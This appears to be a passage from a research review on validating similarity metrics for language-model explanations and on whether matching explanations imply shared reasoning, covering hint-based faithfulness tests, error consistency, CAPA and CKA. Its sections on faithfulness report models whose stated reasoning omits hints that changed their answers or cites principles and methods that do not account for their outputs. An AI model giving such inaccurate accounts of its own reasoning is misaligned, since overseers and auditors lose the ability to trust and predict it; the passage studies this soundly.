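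Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of five prompts for each. They advise using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, since below that there is little shared judgement for a model to preserve. Like the earlier test, this one can't detect a bias that the model shares with the people, such as a response to formal style.

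### Validation by other models

Some studies also replace people in the validation. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three AI models talk together for up to 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The models kept using new words, but the embeddings of their conversations stayed close to where they had started. The conclusion that meaning had "collapsed" depends heavily on whether embedding distance tracks meaning.

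To test the metric, the researchers divided 15 conversations into 1,500 excerpts of ten rounds each and sampled 200 pairs across the full range of distances. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated each pair for similar meaning and topic overlap, without being shown the distances or told which models had written the text.

| Rank correlation with embedding distance | Meaning | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.861 | −0.751 |
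| Claude Opus 5 | −0.717 | −0.731 |

The correlations are negative because greater distance should go with lower similarity. Much of the design is good. The evaluators were blind to the scores, no excerpt appeared in more than one pair, and 20 pairs appeared again in reverse order to test consistency. The two models also agreed well with each other (weighted kappa of 0.841 for meaning).

Two models can agree because they share a weakness, so their agreement is not evidence that people would rate the pairs the same way. Human ratings of even 50 of the 200 pairs would have provided a check. The results also don't separate meaning from topic. For Claude Opus 5, distance followed topic slightly more closely than it followed meaning.

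Another problem is that Kong and colleagues drew pairs from all the conversations together. Only 6.6% of the possible pairs come from the same conversation, so the 200 they drew probably include about 13 such pairs. The main finding concerns small distances between early and late parts of one conversation, and a correlation across very different conversations is weak evidence that the metric measures those small distances well.

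This may also help explain why embeddings did so much better here than in the study by Qiu and colleagues, where their correlation with meaning was 0.417. Excerpts from different conversations can have different subjects, which embeddings detect easily, while two responses to the same question share a subject and differ only in finer ways. The raters, encoders and texts also differed between the studies, which could account for some of the gap. Still, explanations of the same question are clearly more like two responses to one question than like excerpts from different conversations.

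### A validation procedure

A researcher who wants to report how often models give the same explanation could proceed as follows.

1. **State the criterion and the claim.** For example, two explanations match if they name the same main cause, and the study will estimate the share of matching pairs for each pair of developers.
2. **Draw two sets of pairs.** One is a random sample of the pairs in the study, spread over as many questions as possible. The other contains constructed cases, such as reversals, full rewrites, changes of style and explanations that share a topic but not a cause.
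3. **Have at least three qualified people label every pair.** They should not know who wrote the texts or what the metric's scores are. If alpha is below about 0.2, rewrite the instructions and start again.
4. **Divide the questions into a development set and a test set.** Keep one family of models out of the development set entirely.
5. **Choose the metric, prompt and cut-off on the development set.** Record them before looking at the test set.
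6. **Measure performance on the test set.** Give intervals based on resampling whole questions. Report the share of matches accepted and the share of non-matches rejected, and show results for the constructed cases separately.
7. **Compare the metric with simple alternatives on the same pairs.** Word overlap and difference in length are the minimum. If the metric adds nothing to them, use a different metric or have people do the labelling.
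8. **Score all the pairs and correct the rate.** Use the random sample for this, with a separate correction for each group of models and an interval for each corrected figure. If some of those pairs helped to choose the metric or cut-off, label a fresh random sample first.
9. **Label a new sample when something changes.** A new encoder version, a new judge, new models or a new kind of question can all change the error that the correction is meant to remove.

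## Whether similar explanations show similar reasoning

When two models keep giving matching explanations, it is tempting to conclude that they reason alike. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The metric tracks shared ideas.
2. The similarity between the explanations exceeds a suitable baseline.
3. Each explanation reflects what produced its model's answer.
4. The match does not come only from training text that both models learned from, or from a shared style of justifying answers.
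5. Therefore, the models reason alike.

Researchers can test the first two premises with human ratings and a good baseline, because those premises are only about the texts. The premises about faithfulness and shared sources concern how the texts were written, so comparing the texts can't settle them.

For similar explanations to show similar reasoning, both have to be faithful. If each model's explanations are faithful 70% of the time, independently of the other's, both are faithful in only 49% of pairs. The explanations also have to be fairly complete. Suppose each model's answer depends on three factors, and each explanation mentions only the one factor that the models share. What each explanation says is accurate, but it omits the two factors that the models don't share.

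### Similar scores with different justifications

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked seven models from different companies to score 1,946 earnings calls, in which a company's managers answer questions from financial analysts. Every model received the same text, definitions and scales. Each model scored qualities such as sentiment and political risk and gave a short justification for each score.

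The average rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.52 across 13 measures. Sentiment had the highest correlation, at 0.85, but the models' justifications for their sentiment scores had an average cosine similarity of only 0.69. Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that models can agree on a score while interpreting the text differently.

They may be right, but the cosine similarity of 0.69 is weak evidence. It isn't on the same scale as the rank correlation of 0.85, and like any cosine, it needs a baseline and validation against human ratings.

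The justifications were most alike for political risk, with an average cosine of 0.73. But two of the models gave a political risk score of zero to more than 99% of the calls, and the other five found some risk in only 12% to 42%. Most justifications were therefore for a score of zero, and there are few ways to write that a text doesn't mention politics.

Models also cited the same evidence for very different scores. On a call in which Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave a political risk score of 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of 0. Qwen was one of the two models that scored nearly every call as zero, so the gap probably reflects what the models generally count as political risk rather than how they read this call.

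In a much smaller study, *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026), two cybersecurity experts and two language models rated 71 short explanations using the same rubric and justified their ratings. The experts' justifications varied more in meaning, as measured by cosine similarity, than the models' did, even when the experts gave the same rating. Cotoranu takes this as a sign that agreement on a rating does not imply shared reasoning, which seems fair for the experts. The models' justifications could be more similar because the models share reasons or because they write in a similar way. Two evaluators of each kind are also too few to generalise from.

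### Whether explanations are faithful

The earnings calls also provide a simple case of an explanation that doesn't fit its answer. One measure required the total number of words in a text. DeepSeek's model wrote that it estimated this by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. For English, that would give a total that is about right or somewhat too high, but the model's totals were about a tenth of the true number. Either it underestimated the number of characters by a factor of ten or more, or it didn't get its totals the way it described.

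In most tests of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They found that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Two models given the same hint could therefore switch to the same wrong answer and write similar arguments for it without mentioning the hint.

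Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning trace instead. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes or replaced whole traces with dots, then checked whether the model's answer changed. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A model asked about the cold spoon might well give the same answer with or without its trace. That would remove one reason to believe it, though the trace could still be true.

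Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested newer models that developers had trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed trace is not necessarily more faithful.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. If those two models' omissions were independent, both would acknowledge the hint in about 36% of cases. A keyword count also showed acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap that large suggests studies comparing only the short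 explanations shown to users may miss much of what influenced the models.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. All 15 disclosed a hint's influence less often when the hint came through a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message.

These rates also depend on how they are measured. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer. The faithfulness rate was 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% with the same search backed by a panel of language models, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude applied a stricter criterion, counting a trace as faithful only if it treated the hint as a reason for the answer. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the rate was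 97.3% with the panel method and 53.9% with Claude. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Claude's judgements.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to hint tests in general because a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer. An explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. They ran two other tests on traces that a hint test had labelled unfaithful. One checks whether the answer changes when researchers replace the trace with dots, and the other checks whether it changes when they make the model unlearn one of the trace's steps. For some models, more than half of these traces passed. They also sampled many traces for each question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and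 below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata.

The sampling result is less reassuring than it looks. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 90% of the time, but a reader who saw only one trace would usually find no mention. The broader objection gives a good reason not to call incomplete explanations false, but it doesn't show that models with similar explanations reason similarly, because the models may differ in the factors their explanations leave out.

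Researchers also have no general faithfulness score to apply to every explanation in a study. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that even tests with a known correct result define that result for particular tasks, which limits how far their findings apply to other tasks.

### A common stock of justifications

People can give the same explanation for answers they reached in different ways. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack access to the processes behind their judgements and explain them using general beliefs about how such judgements are made. If so, two people with the same general beliefs would give the same explanation even if different things had influenced them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this with the explanations that language models give, while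 noting that people may still report some information that did play a part in their thinking. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which surely include many accounts of why metal feels cold. If two models give the same explanation of this, it is therefore weak evidence about how either one reached its answer.

One way to check is to see whether a model's explanation contains anything specific to that model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar case that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. They made each prediction both with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement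 that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to about 37% across the 18 models, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

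| Family of the model whose answers are predicted | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanation was always more useful than one from another model family, which they see as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. For comparing models, it matters more that the advantage was small, since another family's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the same benefit. Perhaps the models use similar criteria, so that an explanation of one also describes the others, or perhaps any sensible account of heart disease helps to predict any competent model's behaviour. Either way, most of what makes an explanation useful is not specific to the model that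 wrote it, so a match between two models' explanations reveals little about what sets that pair apart from others.

### Answers to altered questions

Changing the question can show whether a model uses the reason it gives. Suppose two models both say the metal spoon feels colder because metal carries heat away from the hand faster. We could then ask both models how the same spoons would feel in a sauna at 60°C. The metal spoon would feel hotter there, because heat would flow into the hand and metal would transfer it faster. A model that applies its explanation should get this right, while one that only associates metal with cold may not.

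Mayne and colleagues found a case in which two models both failed this kind of test. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. A good metric would probably rate the two explanations as similar, but the stated principle can't account for either model's answers. Both models may have decided by giving weight to the sex of the people at risk, which is not the reason they gave. However, the researchers collected only one answer per version from each model, so some of the change could be chance.

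Similar reasoning tends to go with similar conclusions. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) had eight models judge stories about personal conflicts while reasoning in English or in Chinese. The verdicts differed in 14.5% of the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, and in 2.9% of the pairs that were in the top quarter for similarity of both reasoning and final explanation. This is evidence that stated reasons are related to verdicts, although texts that argue for the same verdict will naturally resemble each other.

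If two models respond in the same way to many altered questions, they are probably sensitive to the same features, at least within the range tested. They could still differ in how they get from those features to an answer. One might recall a rule about metal in hot rooms while the other works out which way the heat flows.

### Shared errors

Researchers can also compare models' mistakes, which requires no explanations. A shared wrong answer is better evidence of shared reasoning than a shared right answer, which is weak evidence because many different methods lead to the right answer.

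Accurate models will often be right together by chance, so the comparison needs a correction. Error consistency, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, counts how often two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, independent models would coincide on a share

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of the questions, and the corrected score is

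error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If two models each have 90% accuracy and make errors independently, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. If two real models with the same accuracy are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

This score treats any two mistakes as a match, even if the models chose different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues, who found that LLM judges favour similar models, measured similarity with a refinement called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). For multiple-choice questions,

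observed = average over questions of Σᵢ p₁(i) p₂(i),

expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(m − 1),

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Here p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. If only the chosen answers are available, each gets a probability of 1.

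Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 85% of the questions and both are wrong on 5%. Their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813. CAPA is 0.46 if they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong (observed agreement 0.90), and 0.20 if they always choose different ones (observed agreement 0.85). Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases.

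Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors. In the most extreme case, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them. Agreement that close suggests a common origin more than it suggests that the two models developed the same way of thinking independently.

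Even a high CAPA doesn't require shared reasoning. Suppose two models always answer the same 80% of the questions correctly. On the rest, each independently picks at random, with equal odds, between the right answer and the same wrong option. Each model is then right 90% of the time. They are both right on 85% of the questions and both wrong on 5%, always with the same wrong answer. Error consistency is again 0.44 and CAPA is 0.46, although the models share only the set of questions they guess on and the wrong option they might pick on each.

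Tempting options seem to be common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors. Young notes that about 6.7% of the answers in MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, are wrong. If two models give the true answer to such a question, the benchmark counts it as a shared mistake. For a model that scores 90%, errors in the key could account for up to two-thirds of its apparent mistakes.

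A better baseline can solve part of this problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffled the wrong answers of GPT-4.1 and several Claude models to estimate how often they would match by chance, given each model's tendency to pick certain options. It found signs that the two companies' models share some confident errors, but the comparison covered only 46 questions. For each pair of models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how tempting each wrong answer is from how often the other models agree when they get the question wrong. A pair that agrees more often than this baseline is more alike than models usually are. However, the correction also removes agreement caused by faulty reasoning that all the models share, so a score near zero wouldn't show that the pair reasons differently.

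### Similarity inside the models

With access to a model's internals, researchers can compare its representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. Two models' representations usually differ in length and in what each number stands for, so a direct cosine is meaningless. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by first comparing problems within each model. It makes a table of how similar one model's representations of every two problems are, makes the same table for the other model, and takes the cosine between the tables. If X and Y contain one row per problem, with the average row subtracted,

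CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means that the two models have the same pattern of similarities between problems.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) applied this to models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models process their input in similar ways but do not share reasoning strategies.

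The high CKA is poor evidence of shared reasoning. Models with random, untrained weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models in the same test. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the models' common design. Pairs of models that gave different answers even had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

The low figure is weaker evidence of different reasoning than Usama and Chang suggest. They took the representations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, but a model that solves a problem in several written steps does much of its computation later. The last layers at that token also prepare the first word of the reply, so they may differ only because the models begin their replies differently. Elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop seems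 to depend on how the layers are divided.

Mathematics was also an exception to one of the paper's main patterns. In the other three subjects, representations were more alike on problems that most models failed, but in mathematics they were more alike on problems that most models solved. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it still needs testing.

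Finding the same information in two models does not show that either of them uses it. A classifier trained to predict from one model's representations whether its answers were correct was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the part of the representation that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. Better evidence would come from changing something specific in both models, such as how they represent the direction of heat flow, and checking whether both answers change as expected.

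### Why visible agreement still matters

One reply to these objections is that people read explanations, not internal computations. A student who asks three chatbots why a metal spoon feels cold needs to know whether they name the same cause and whether that cause is correct. How each chatbot arrived at its explanation hardly matters to the student. Likewise, if two lenders' models give different reasons for refusing the same applicant, the applicant has a problem whether or not the reasons are faithful. Sun and colleagues found that a model's reasoning differed between languages, and those differences matter to its users in the same way.

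Explanations also affect what other models conclude. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, removed any stated answer from one model's reasoning trace and gave the trace to other models. On a set of medical calculations, sharing a trace raised the rate at which models gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%. Some of the shared answers were wrong. A trace can therefore lead other models to the same answer whether or not it describes how the first model reached it.

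The reply is convincing for readers who want to learn about the subject or check that the stated reasons are consistent and permissible, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to predict what the models will do next. An auditor who read that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both avoid active measures would have predicted both models' behavior wrongly, and would have felt more confident because the two agreed.

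### Weaker claims and a direct test

Each kind of evidence can support a narrower claim than "the models reason alike". The table applies these claims to the spoon question and shows how each could be true of two models that reason differently.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | How the models could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Matching explanations, above a baseline from the same question | Both models state that heat flow is the cause | Both repeat a textbook sentence, but only one can apply it to a sauna |
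| Matching explanations that are also faithful | Heat flow played a part in both answers | One also relies on a link between "metal" and "cold" that it doesn't mention |
| Shared errors, above chance | Both models find the same questions hard or the same wrong answers tempting | One misunderstands heat and the other misreads the question |
| Same answers to altered questions | Both models respond to the same features, within the range tested | One recalls a rule and the other works out the heat flow |
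| Similar representations | Both models group the problems in similar ways | They use different parts of the representation to answer |

Researchers could also test directly whether similar explanations indicate similar reasoning. They would take pairs of models that gave the same answer to a question and group the pairs by whether their explanations name the same cause. They would then give both models altered versions of the question and record how often their answers agree. If pairs with matching explanations agreed on 85% of the altered versions and pairs with different explanations agreed on 70%, matching explanations would be some evidence of shared criteria. If both groups agreed on 70%, the explanations would add no evidence beyond the shared answer. Researchers should compare the groups separately for each question, because an easy question could produce both matching explanations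 and matching answers.
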